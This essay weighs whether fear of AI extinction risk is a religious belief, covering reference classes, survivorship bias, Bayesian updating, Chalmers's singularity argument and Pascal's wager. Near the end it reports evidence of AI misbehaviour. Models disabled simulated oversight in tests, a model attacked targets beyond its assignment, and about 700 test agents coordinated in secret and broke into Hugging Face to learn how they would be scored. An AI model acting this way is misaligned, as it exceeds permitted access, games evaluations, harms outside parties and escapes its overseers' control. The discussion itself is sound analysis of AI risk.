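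That suggests the war mattered more than the doctrine, although Christianity still supplied much of the vocabulary. In *Man and Metals* (1932), T. A. Rickard warned that weapons made from metal might destroy civilisation. He compared his contemporaries to the Gadarene swine, Belshazzar and the people of Nineveh, but his evidence came from the First World War. A reader who noticed only the biblical images would have underrated the warning, because the next world war began seven years later.

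### Whether a religious ancestry makes a belief unjustified

Even if the fear of AI descends from Christianity, that wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken. Historians have argued that Descartes sought certainty, and arrived at "I think, therefore I am", because the late medieval idea of an all-powerful God troubled him. That may explain why he wanted the argument, but it doesn't make the argument unsound, and philosophers who reject it do so for other reasons.

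A belief's origin matters when the belief has no other support. Suppose a man dreams that a bridge will collapse. He could have had the dream whether or not the bridge was safe, so it gives the council no reason to close it. If an engineer then finds cracks in the supports, the council should close the bridge, and the dream is irrelevant. Someone who fears AI only because they grew up with the Book of Revelation is like the dreamer. Laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight are closer to the engineer's inspection, though they are much less conclusive.

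The premise that a belief descended from religion is unjustified is therefore true only of beliefs that have no other support. To apply it to AI risk, a critic has to show that the evidence for the risk is poor, and a critic who can show that doesn't need the religious history.

### Distortion without refutation

Moynihan draws a more modest conclusion from the history. He accepts that AI could pose existential risks, and says that the recurrence of theological themes is a reason to describe those risks carefully. If an idea was popular long before anyone tested it, part of its present appeal may have nothing to do with evidence.

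Moynihan's example is Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote with evident self-pity about the heat death of the universe, the distant point at which it runs out of usable energy. Moynihan thinks Russell could feel cheated of eternity only because part of him still felt entitled to it. This gives a reader no reason to doubt the physics, but some reason to doubt Russell's conclusion that heat death makes human effort pointless, because that conclusion depends on the feeling.

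For AI, the corresponding conclusion is the millennial hope that an aligned superintelligence would settle everything for good. Moynihan objects that people reason well only if they can correct themselves. Permanently fixing an AI to today's values would preserve a picture of humanity that later generations would probably find mistaken. He also worries that people who believe everything depends on one imminent decision tend to act rashly. That could apply to someone racing to build a benevolent superintelligence as much as to someone trying to stop it. Neither objection affects the five steps of the risk argument, which concern what happens if alignment fails.

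Religion could also have influenced how people picture the catastrophe itself. In the familiar story, a single powerful being arrives at a single moment. The economist Robin Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have described more decentralised futures, in which many AI systems take over more of the economy and people gradually lose the ability to steer it. These futures are harder to turn into a memorable story, so they may get less attention than the evidence for them deserves. A reader who suspects a Christian influence could reasonably shift some of their belief from the sudden version to the gradual one without changing their overall estimate of the risk.

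### The record of failed predictions

The argument from past failures has a better form than the genetic argument, because a track record is evidence. Forecasters often start with a reference class, the set of past cases they use to estimate how likely a new claim is to be true. The critic says that predictions of the world's imminent end have always failed, and that the warning about AI is another such prediction.

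Palladium notes that, in living memory, people have expected nuclear war, pollution, the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and that many now expect AI to do it. So far nothing has. Palladium distinguishes these fears from the beliefs of earlier Christian movements, which had similar effects on believers but promised a permanent utopia. The essay also says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the trend.

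Judging the predictions on the list separately shows that not all of them failed. The forecasters who expected overpopulation to cause mass starvation and worldwide wars over resources were wrong. Most warnings about nuclear war described what would happen if one broke out, and none has. Global warming is still under way. The writers of the 1930s were wrong that civilisation would end, but some of them predicted the bombing of cities, which happened in the Second World War. Palladium credits them with foreseeing its form, though they exaggerated its effect on how wars are won.

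Many warnings also describe a risk rather than a certainty. If five independent dangers each had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all five would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. Civilisation would probably survive even though all five warnings were accurate.

Warnings can change the outcome too. The fear of another industrial war helped produce the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships. Those efforts failed to prevent one, but if they had succeeded, the people who raised the alarm would probably look foolish today.

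### Choosing the reference class

Critics of AI risk tend to compare it to a narrow class of claims that a godlike being is coming, perhaps soon, and that people will live in paradise if they prepare properly and perish if they don't. Every earlier claim of that form has failed. Someone can make this comparison without thinking AI is safe, since they may only want to point out how the warning sounds to an outsider.

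Defenders prefer a wider class, which covers any warning of a sudden transformation that sounded incredible at the time. They offer cases like these:

- In 1942, a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming, in ten years or a hundred, and that humanity might go extinct if it doesn't prepare.
- In January 2020, a doctor says that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a whole province at once.
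- In 1519, a scout tells the Aztec court that strangers have landed on the coast in enormous ships.

The bomb took three years, the pandemic did kill millions, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. These cases show that a few people can correctly foresee a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. But defenders chose them because the predictions came true, and doctors have also raised the alarm about outbreaks that fizzled out. None of the three cases ended in human extinction either. The physicist was right about the weapon, but so far not about the end of humanity. The Aztec case is the closest to losing control to a more capable opponent, but even there the invaders had help from disease and local allies, and they were human beings with recognisable aims.

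The successful warnings were also all predictions of harm. Promises of paradise that came true are much harder to find. So the narrow class combines a promise of paradise, which has an almost hopeless record, with a threat of harm, which has a mixed one. The record of such promises should worry a person who expects AI to bring heaven on earth, but a person who accepts only the five-step argument has made no such promise and can reasonably object to being classed with people who have.

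A more careful argument compares AI researchers with two other groups that predict catastrophe, climate scientists and evangelical Christians who expect the end times. Because so many such predictions have failed, each group has to show how its own differ from the failures and why that difference makes them more reliable. The evangelicals rely on scripture, which has no history of accurate forecasts. Climate scientists do much better. In an assessment of 17 early climate models, all of them correctly projected warming, and ten also matched the observed rate. Climate scientists also describe a gradual process with known physical causes.

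In this comparison, AI researchers look more like the evangelicals, because they often predict a sudden break with the past and their field has a history of overpromising. In 1973 James Lighthill reported that most British AI researchers were disappointed by what 25 years of work had achieved. Japan's trade ministry later put about $850 million into a "Fifth Generation" computing project that ended in 1992 far short of its aims.

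But this comparison judges climate science by its intermediate predictions and AI researchers by their final one, and neither field's worst forecast has yet come true. If AI's intermediate predictions count too, the early ones expected progress too soon, but more recent ones have expected it too late. A Google program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, sooner than many had expected, and in a later forecasting exercise, first-year progress on AI benchmarks was well ahead of the forecasters' predictions. The old failures were also about when machines would become capable, so they don't show that researchers were wrong about what such machines would do.

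A warning can also deserve to be taken seriously before it has a track record. Scientists proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone had measured a warming climate. But the idea drew on the physics of heat, which worked in many other places. Researchers have no theory nearly as dependable for predicting what goals an AI system will acquire in training. A critic can point to this difference between the two fields without mentioning religion. An apocalyptic tone doesn't distinguish them, since parts of the environmental movement share it.

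The table illustrates how much the choice of class affects the estimate. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of another success from a short record, which divides the number of successes plus one by the number of cases plus two. The records are invented because no agreed counts exist.

| Reference class | Invented record | Estimate for the next case | What the estimate is about |
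|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end | 0 right out of 198 | 0.5% | The prophecy comes true |
| Technical warnings of disaster | 5 right out of 22 | 25% | A disaster of the kind described happens |
| Predictions of a new technology | 17 right out of 28 | 60% | The technology arrives |

The highest estimate is 120 times the lowest, though the facts about AI are the same in every row. The estimates also measure different things, and none is a probability of extinction. A forecaster could use predictions of new technology to assess the first step of the AI argument, that systems will become much more capable. For the later steps, they would need evidence about alignment and control, because no past case includes a machine more capable than its makers.

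Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, go further and say that using the past to dismiss the danger "stands on shaky ground" because AI progresses so unpredictably. They side firmly with those who fear AI, but if history is no guide to AI, that side cannot use the atomic bomb as a guide either.

Relying on a reference class for everything leads to absurd results. Someone who did so would give Christianity about a 31% chance of being true, because about 31% of people are Christians, and would put the chance that they are asleep right now at one in three. Always trusting personal reasoning over the reference class fails too, since every failed prophet believed that their own case was different. A group that wants to be treated as an exception needs to offer evidence outsiders can check, such as a good record on scored forecasts.

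### Why survivors count only failures

Forecasts of human extinction differ from others because nobody is left to record one that comes true. Anyone who looks back over extinction forecasts will therefore find that all of them failed, however dangerous the world was.

Suppose 200 worlds each receive ten warnings of extinction. In 100 dangerous worlds, each warning has a 10% chance of coming true, and about 35 of those worlds survive all ten. In 100 safe worlds, each warning has a 0.1% chance, and about 99 survive. Historians in every surviving world record ten warnings and no extinctions, so they can't tell from the record which kind of world they live in.

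Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence that a world is safe. On one view it is, because 99 of the 134 surviving worlds are safe, so a survivor should be about 74% confident of living in a safe one. On another view, survivors learn nothing from surviving, because they could not have observed anything else. Even the first view supports only moderate confidence, much less than "these predictions always fail" implies.

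The selection effect doesn't excuse prophets who gave a date. Someone who said the world would end in 1844 was wrong, and people can fairly trust them less. It also doesn't apply to disasters that leave witnesses, such as famines, wars and the collapse of governments. People might also live to describe a permanent loss of control to AI, so the fact that this hasn't happened is ordinary evidence, though limited because the systems so far have been weak. The selection effect only removes one reason for dismissing extinction and is not a reason to expect it.

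Researchers can avoid the problem for some natural dangers by using other records. Geologists, for example, use traces in rock rather than anyone's predictions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but superintelligence has left no such traces.

### How much apocalyptic talk should change an estimate

Resemblance to religion could still be a clue, in the way that a salesman's nervousness is a clue about a used car. How strong a clue depends on how often apocalyptic talk accompanies true warnings and how often it accompanies false ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two rates with the estimate a person started from:

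estimate after hearing the talk = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the starting estimate, t is the share of true warnings that come with apocalyptic talk, and f is the share of false warnings that do. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 warnings are true, so the starting estimate is 10%. Suppose also that apocalyptic talk accompanies 80% of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones. Then 80 true warnings and 810 false ones come with such talk. Someone who hears one of these should put its chance of being true at 80 out of 890, or about 9%, which is only slightly below the starting estimate.

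If the talk accompanies 40% of true warnings and 80% of false ones, 40 of the 760 warnings it accompanies are true, and the estimate falls to about 5%. The talk would have to be eleven times as common among false warnings as among true ones for the estimate to fall to 1%.

| True warnings with apocalyptic talk | False warnings with apocalyptic talk | Estimate if the talk is present | Estimate if it is absent |
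|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 9% | 18% |
| 40% | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 8% | 88% | 1% | 46% |

Critics seldom mention the consequence in the last column. If apocalyptic talk makes a warning less credible, its absence has to make a warning more credible. Yudkowsky says that everyone will die, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses loss of control in the language of a technical committee. A critic who takes the danger less seriously because of Yudkowsky's tone should take it more seriously because of the report's, or explain why only one of them counts.

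Any supposed danger big enough to threaten civilisation will probably lead at least one person to describe it in apocalyptic terms. The rate of such talk would then be close to 100% for both real and unreal dangers, so finding one person who talks this way would hardly change the estimated probability that the danger is real.

Someone may base their initial estimate of AI risk on the record of religious prophecies because the warning resembles them. If they then lower the estimate because the warning sounds religious, they count the same evidence twice.

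To treat resemblance to religion as strong evidence against a warning, a critic would need to know how often true warnings sound apocalyptic and how often false ones do. Estimating those rates would require a list of past warnings, including quiet and forgotten ones, compiled without regard to which came true. People who didn't know the outcomes would then have to judge which warnings sounded apocalyptic. The parallels that scholars of religion have collected can't be used to estimate the rates, because the scholars chose those cases for their likeness to religion.

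The critic would also need to show that religious language still helps distinguish true warnings from false ones when their technical support is equally good. A buyer can learn something from a car salesman's nervousness before a mechanic has looked at the car, but little after a thorough inspection. Some specific habits might pass this test better than a general religious tone. For instance, a forecaster who moves the predicted date each time it passes has shown something about how they treat evidence.

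### How often people make the religion argument

People seldom rely on the comparison with religion in long conversations about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews often last two to three hours. The current version of the study covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

The researchers used three language models to process the transcripts. Two models separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the reasoning into conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment, and added premises the guest had left unstated. A third model compared the two results and made the final version. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions. The researchers then formed 9,182 pairs of optimistic and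 pessimistic arguments about extinction and had the models look for where each pair first diverged.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by comparing the models' output with summaries they had analysed themselves. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. After the researchers revised the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation.

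The models grouped the optimists' causal arguments about extinction into 38 types. Only one guest argued, once, that talk of doom is a religion-like error. The most common argument, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, came from ten guests. Other explanations for the fear were also rare. Two guests attributed it to a century of films and stories about robots, and one to the status anxiety of clever men. Pessimists explained their opponents' psychology more often, with six blaming complacency, denial or self-censorship for the neglect of AI safety.

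These counts probably understate how common the religion argument is elsewhere. The guests on one podcast are not a random sample, and a three-hour interview leaves more room for explanation than a social media post. The method also removes digressions, where passing remarks about cults would usually appear, before the analysis begins. The 38 types cover only causal arguments, so they might not include a guest's argument that simply defined the fear of AI as a religion.

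Andreessen's interview shows that an argument can use the word "religious" without depending on it. One premise that Truong and colleagues extracted from the interview is that claims without testable hypotheses are "unfalsifiable religious speculation rather than science". The premise would support the same conclusion without the word "religious". When the models compared his reasoning with Yudkowsky's, they traced the disagreement to whether the extinction argument has any testable content and whether its account of an AI escaping human control is coherent.

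## Whether belief in AI risk rests on faith or on evidence

When Andreessen calls the fear of AI "unfalsifiable religious speculation", he is complaining both that people hold the belief without evidence and that no evidence could show it to be wrong. A belief can have either fault without the other.

### Fideism and unfalsifiability

Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without evidence or against it. The term describes a person's reasons for believing a claim, whereas unfalsifiability is a property of the claim itself, meaning that no observation anyone could make would count against it.

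Whether a claim can be tested is a separate question from whether there is good reason to believe it. If a man throws a die into the sea, he can be 83% confident that it didn't land on a six, because five of its six faces show other numbers, even though his claim can't be tested in practice. A woman who feels in her heart that the world will end on Friday has no evidence for her prediction, although anyone can test it by waiting until Saturday.

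The claim "AI will end humanity one day" is unfalsifiable unless it includes a deadline, because a believer can always wait longer. The claim that AI will never end humanity is no easier to test, because only human extinction could refute it, and nobody would be left to observe that. Both sides therefore have to argue about the steps that would lead to extinction, which researchers can test.

People can still make a testable step untestable if they call a model dangerous when it misbehaves in a test and say it was hiding its aims when it behaves well. The suspicion has some basis, because a capable system with bad aims would have a reason to behave well while people were watching. But, as with apocalyptic talk, if bad behaviour raises someone's estimate of the risk, good behaviour has to lower it. To keep the claim testable, they would need to name a test that a system hiding its aims would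 probably fail, such as one it couldn't distinguish from real work.

### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

The charge of fideism has mostly been aimed at belief in the "singularity", and the philosopher David Chalmers gave that belief its most careful defence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and split it into premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one was false. He defines three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

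1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every premise is also conditional on there being no "defeaters", which are disasters, a loss of interest or deliberate efforts at prevention. Someone who expects governments to ban the technology therefore isn't disagreeing with him.

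He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people keep getting better at simulating machines, so they should eventually be able to simulate a brain. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The extension premise depends on how people make the first AI. Some methods can't easily be improved. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that better sex wouldn't produce cleverer babies. A more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be cleverer than the original. But designers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

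The amplification premise needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the 49th generation will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis is perhaps the most promising part of the argument for an opponent to challenge.

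He doesn't present the argument as proof. He put his confidence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", and in a later reply to 26 commentaries he described the paper as a case for taking the possibility seriously. The conclusion also concerns superintelligence, not extinction, so it would support the first of the five steps in the risk argument but doesn't address alignment or control.

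### The charge that believers are fideists

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, compared Chalmers's conclusion with the miracles of the Christian creeds. They argued that both are "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed", meaning that they would matter enormously, nobody has observed them, and they lie far from the present. They didn't claim that the singularity was supernatural. They considered belief in such an event respectable if it rests on a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable, as a rationalist's does, or on direct observation, as an empiricist's does. They called anyone who believes without either a fideist.

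Most of their objections concern the equivalence premise. They begin with the possibility that human minds are more powerful than any digital computer. If that is coherent, they reason, nobody can be certain that computers will match us. This is true, but hardly any forecast is certain. Chalmers had also already answered that his argument doesn't require an AI to be a conventional computer. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers might build machines that use it too.

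Next they looked for visible progress and found none. They wrote in 2012 that a sharp toddler used language far better than any machine, and that no machine could take a mathematical description of a simple function and write a program to compute it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a response printed with the chapter, thought the programming task sounded achievable with the computers of the time. Language models now do both things routinely, so the objection, though reasonable in 2012, no longer holds.

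Their more philosophical objection concerns the extension premise. They had searched the literature for an account of what a superhuman machine could do that a human can't, apart from working faster, and had "come up utterly empty". They didn't think speed alone was enough. If aliens played perfect chess only because their hardware was fast enough to run an algorithm we already know, they argued, we wouldn't consider the aliens a higher form of intelligence.

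Vinge replied that a machine equivalent to a human but running much faster, which he called "weak superhumanity", would at least be a definite target. That answer is good enough for discussing risk, because a human-level opponent that did a year's planning in a day would be dangerous whatever philosophers thought of its intelligence. Bringsjord and his colleagues come close to admitting this in a footnote. They imagine machines that suddenly breach every privacy restriction and exploit the world's data, and they accept that something like this might be likely. They dismiss it only because the machines would have no fundamentally new abilities.

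In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, another chapter of the same book, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) attacks the amplification premise as Kurzweil presents it. He says that natural growth never stays exponential but follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off at a ceiling. The two kinds of growth look alike until the process reaches about 13% of its ceiling, so a roughly sevenfold increase is still to come when the difference becomes obvious. This argument rules out infinite growth but not dangerous machines, because the mathematics doesn't put the ceiling near human ability.

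| Objection | Premise it attacks | Does it reach the five-step risk argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Minds may be more powerful than digital computers | Equivalence | Only if the gap would stop machines from outmanoeuvring people |
| Machines can't converse or write simple programs | Equivalence | No longer, because they now do both |
| Nobody has said what superhuman ability is, apart from speed | Extension | Barely, because speed could be enough |
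| Growth follows S-curves | Amplification | Only if the ceiling is close to human level |
| Each gain is smaller than the last | Amplification | Only if the gains run out close to human level |

These objections are ordinary reasons for thinking that a premise is false or unproven, and none of them shows that anyone believes on faith. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* noticed that Bringsjord's paper says there are arguments for the singularity and tries to debunk them, and wondered whether he knew what "fideist" meant. The commenter has a point under the usual definition, since someone who believes something because of a bad argument is mistaken but isn't relying on faith. The paper is still consistent with its own definition, under which an argument provides no support if even one of its premises is no more likely to be true than false.

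That definition also fits badly with people who assign a probability to superintelligence instead of believing in it. Suppose someone thinks that each of Chalmers's premises, given the ones before it, has a 46% chance of being true, which gives the conclusion a chance of about 10%. This person is reasoning correctly from their estimates, and they don't believe that superintelligence is coming, but they may still consider 10% high enough to worry about. So the charge of fideism has almost no force against the researcher from earlier sections who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, though it has some force against a person who announces that the singularity will happen.

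Bringsjord and his colleagues say that people can put their faith in something that turns out to be true, so they don't rule out the singularity.

### Pascal's wager

Chalmers says that if there is "even a small chance" of a singularity, people would do well to think about what form it might take. To critics this sounds like Pascal's wager. Pascal took the reward of heaven to be infinite. Any chance above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, is infinite, so the size of the chance doesn't matter.

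In the argument about AI, the size of the chance does matter, as long as only the roughly 8 billion people alive today are counted. A 10% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a one-in-a-trillion risk means an expected loss of 0.008 lives. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical safety programme that costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk.

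| Chance of extinction | Expected loss among 8 billion people | Cost of the programme per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million lives | $1,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million lives | $125,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 lives | $125 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 lives | $125 trillion |

A government willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death should fund this programme if the risk is above about 1 in 80,000. People buy insurance against less likely events, but funding the programme would be absurd if the risk were one in a trillion.

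Spending money on a one-in-a-trillion risk stops looking absurd once future generations are counted. If humanity's survival would allow a trillion trillion people to live over the next billion years or more, a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction means an expected loss of a trillion lives. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of an imagined population, and anyone can reverse it by imagining a different one. The comparison to Pascal's wager is fair to this version of the argument. Someone can reject this version and still think AI safety is worth the money, as long as they think the risk is well above 1 in 80,000.

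Roko's Basilisk is closer still to Pascal's wager, because no evidence supports its threat. So is any argument that stops at "you can't rule it out". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make this kind of argument when they complain that people who expect superintelligence to be centuries away ignore a "non-zero possibility" that it will come sooner. Many possibilities are non-zero, so they need to say roughly how likely this one is.

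The wager can also return less obviously, if the 10% is itself a guess. The probability of the five-step argument is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before it. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, while five at 60% give 8%. If every step had a 10% chance, the answer would be 1 in 100,000. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject the objection that failure at any step would prevent the catastrophe, arguing that AI is already harmful and grows more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. Their reply doesn't answer the objection. A defender has to give a probability for each step and justify it, and the serious disagreement is over those justifications.

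Philosophers have long objected to Pascal's wager by pointing out that there might be a different god, who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The equivalent for AI is that work meant to reduce the risk might increase it. A company founded to build AI safely could speed up the race, and a safety technique could make systems more useful, so that people deploy them sooner. The $10 billion programme in the table is worth funding only if it is more likely to help than to harm, and believing in the danger doesn't establish that.

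### A fixed conclusion with changing arguments

Critics also complain that people who fear AI never change their conclusion, only their reasons for it. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 based on hardware trends. He argued that if computer speed doubles every two years, and the engineers run on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. He later marked the article as obsolete and stopped endorsing either the date or the argument, and he is now more pessimistic about AI than almost anyone.

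The reasoning about alignment changed too. Early theorists imagined that programmers would write down a machine's goal, and worried that they would write down the wrong one. The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In deep learning, the method behind current systems, developers don't write down a goal but train a large network until it behaves as they want, without knowing exactly what it has learned. Language models also turned out to be good at working out what people mean, which King Midas's wish-granter failed to do. The worry has since moved from machines taking instructions too literally to machines having aims that nobody chose.

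If people abandon an argument for AI risk but their estimate of the risk stays the same, a critic can fairly ask whether the estimate ever depended on that argument. Suppose someone sees two independent routes to catastrophe, with a 20% chance from badly specified goals and a 10% chance from badly learned ones, for a total of 28%. If they decide that badly specified goals are no longer a problem, their estimate should fall to 10%. If it stays at 28%, they must have found another 18 percentage points of risk elsewhere, which is suspicious if they found it just when they needed it to keep their estimate unchanged.

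Still, a conclusion can be right even if the first argument for it is wrong. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift. The forces he suggested were far too weak to move them, and geologists found a better explanation only decades later. But Wegener also had evidence for drift that didn't depend on the mechanism, such as matching fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause human extinction. People who fear that outcome rely more on their account of the mechanism than Wegener did, so a change in that account should affect their confidence more.

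The usual reply is that deep learning mainly changed when people expect powerful AI, not whether they think it will be dangerous. The record supports the claim about timing. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and Prinz (2013) inferred from his time frames that nobody then alive would see superintelligence unless human lifespans were dramatically extended. Many researchers now discuss superintelligence as years away.

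Shermer joked in *In the Year 9595* (2012) that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". Chalmers collected some predictions that can test this. In 1965 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, 35 years ahead. In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, 12 to 37 years ahead. Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction and Kurzweil's 2005 prediction were both 25 years ahead. Good and Yudkowsky were wrong, and the other two still have until 2030. None of the four predicted ten years, and the more recent *AI 2027* scenario was set only about two years ahead. The forecasters have been overconfident, but the predicted date hasn't simply stayed the same number of years away.

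The reply doesn't fully defend an unchanged estimate of the danger, though. The risk should rise if powerful AI comes sooner, because there is less time to solve alignment, and fall if systems understand instructions better than anyone expected. These effects could cancel out, but that would be a coincidence, and someone whose estimate hasn't moved since 2010 ought to be able to explain why.

Sceptics can also keep a conclusion after their argument for it fails. Bringsjord and his colleagues named specific tasks that machines couldn't do, and machines can now do them. A sceptic might respond by replacing "machines can't write programs" with "writing programs isn't real intelligence". Vinge was already complaining in 2012 that people call each milestone trivial as soon as a machine passes it.

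### What the events of 2025 and 2026 added

For most of this history, the argument about misaligned systems rested on almost no observations, but that has changed. Early evidence came from the laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight, though the researchers had told those models to reach their goal at all costs. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

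This supports the third step of the risk argument, that developers can't reliably set a system's aims, and it makes the discussion technical by giving a rate for a named system. It also counts against the hope that more capable models will automatically be better at staying within their limits, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The attacks were simulated, and the public can't use the model without those safeguards.

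In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large number of AI agents, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored.

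That motive makes the incident more relevant to the risk argument than ordinary hacking would be. The agents had the narrow aim of doing well in a test, and they pursued it by getting access to something outside the test. This is a small, real example of instrumental convergence, the fourth step. It also weakens the objection that a system would need hatred or a wish for power to do harm. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so the developers were not in control throughout.

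This incident is still very far from extinction. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, so people had selected and directed them to break into things, though not into that company. Hundreds of them didn't join in. METR's finding about motive is evidence of cheating, but not of any wish to escape for good or harm anyone. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew. In Thorstad's terms, the incident supports the claim that some agents will seek access that helps them reach a goal, but it provides little evidence about whether any would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity.

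People will disagree about how much this evidence should change their estimates, and they can explain why in numbers. Suppose someone put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and thinks such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that will be fine. Their estimate should rise to about 18%. If they think it is only 1.2 times as likely, because careless testing causes accidents in both kinds of world, their estimate should rise to about 12%. Someone might even argue that it should fall, since a contained accident warns people while they can still act. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related sceptical argument that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene. July's events show that such checkpoints exist and that the people responsible can intervene late.

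The grading of *AI 2027* provides evidence about forecasters rather than machines. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and published the results in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described, while the group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule. If the slower pace continued, an event the scenario places two years after its start would occur about three years and one month after it.

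The forecasters graded themselves, so they may have been generous, especially on the descriptive predictions. But they published checkable claims and later reported that they had predicted faster progress than occurred, which makes it hard to call those claims unfalsifiable. The result makes it more reasonable to trust the group about the next year or two of AI progress. It gives much less support to the scenario's ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone, because none of the graded predictions was about what goals a superhuman system would have.

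### Whether believers dig in when a prophecy fails

Critics who expect AI forecasters to ignore failed predictions often cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes the small group that formed around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it struck. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to share its beliefs.

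Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, Martin then received a "Christmas message" saying that her group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. Members who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and looked for converts. The psychologists argued that people who have given up a great deal for a belief can't bear to find that it is false, so they look for others to share it. A year after the book was published, Festinger developed the idea into the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict.

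In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly compares the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes and argues that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. According to the book, more than fifty people received an announcement of the prophecy and none published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* had printed it in September. Martin believed that the aliens had told her to spread the news.

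The book also treated similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell them cemetery plots. The psychologists included this in a period when the group supposedly made little effort to win converts. On 18 December, after the saucers had first failed to arrive, Martin lectured a visiting airman for an hour and a half, and the psychologists used this to show how much energy the group was putting into persuasion.

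The notes also show how much the observers influenced the group. Riecken, a psychologist, had become "Brother Henry", a figure of great spiritual importance to its members. On the night the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two most important followers, went after him and gave a speech about why he could not allow himself to doubt. Riecken came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the Christmas message. That message is the book's best evidence that believers spontaneously rescue a failed prophecy, but Martin wrote it after Riecken had attacked her first explanation and then encouraged her to try again.

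Afterwards the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy. Other researchers had already failed to find the same effect elsewhere. A Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse didn't happen in the early 1960s didn't try to win converts, and a Baha'i group studied in the 1980s shrank and lost enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions led to less preaching. Kelly adds that groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than those that collapse, so scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive.

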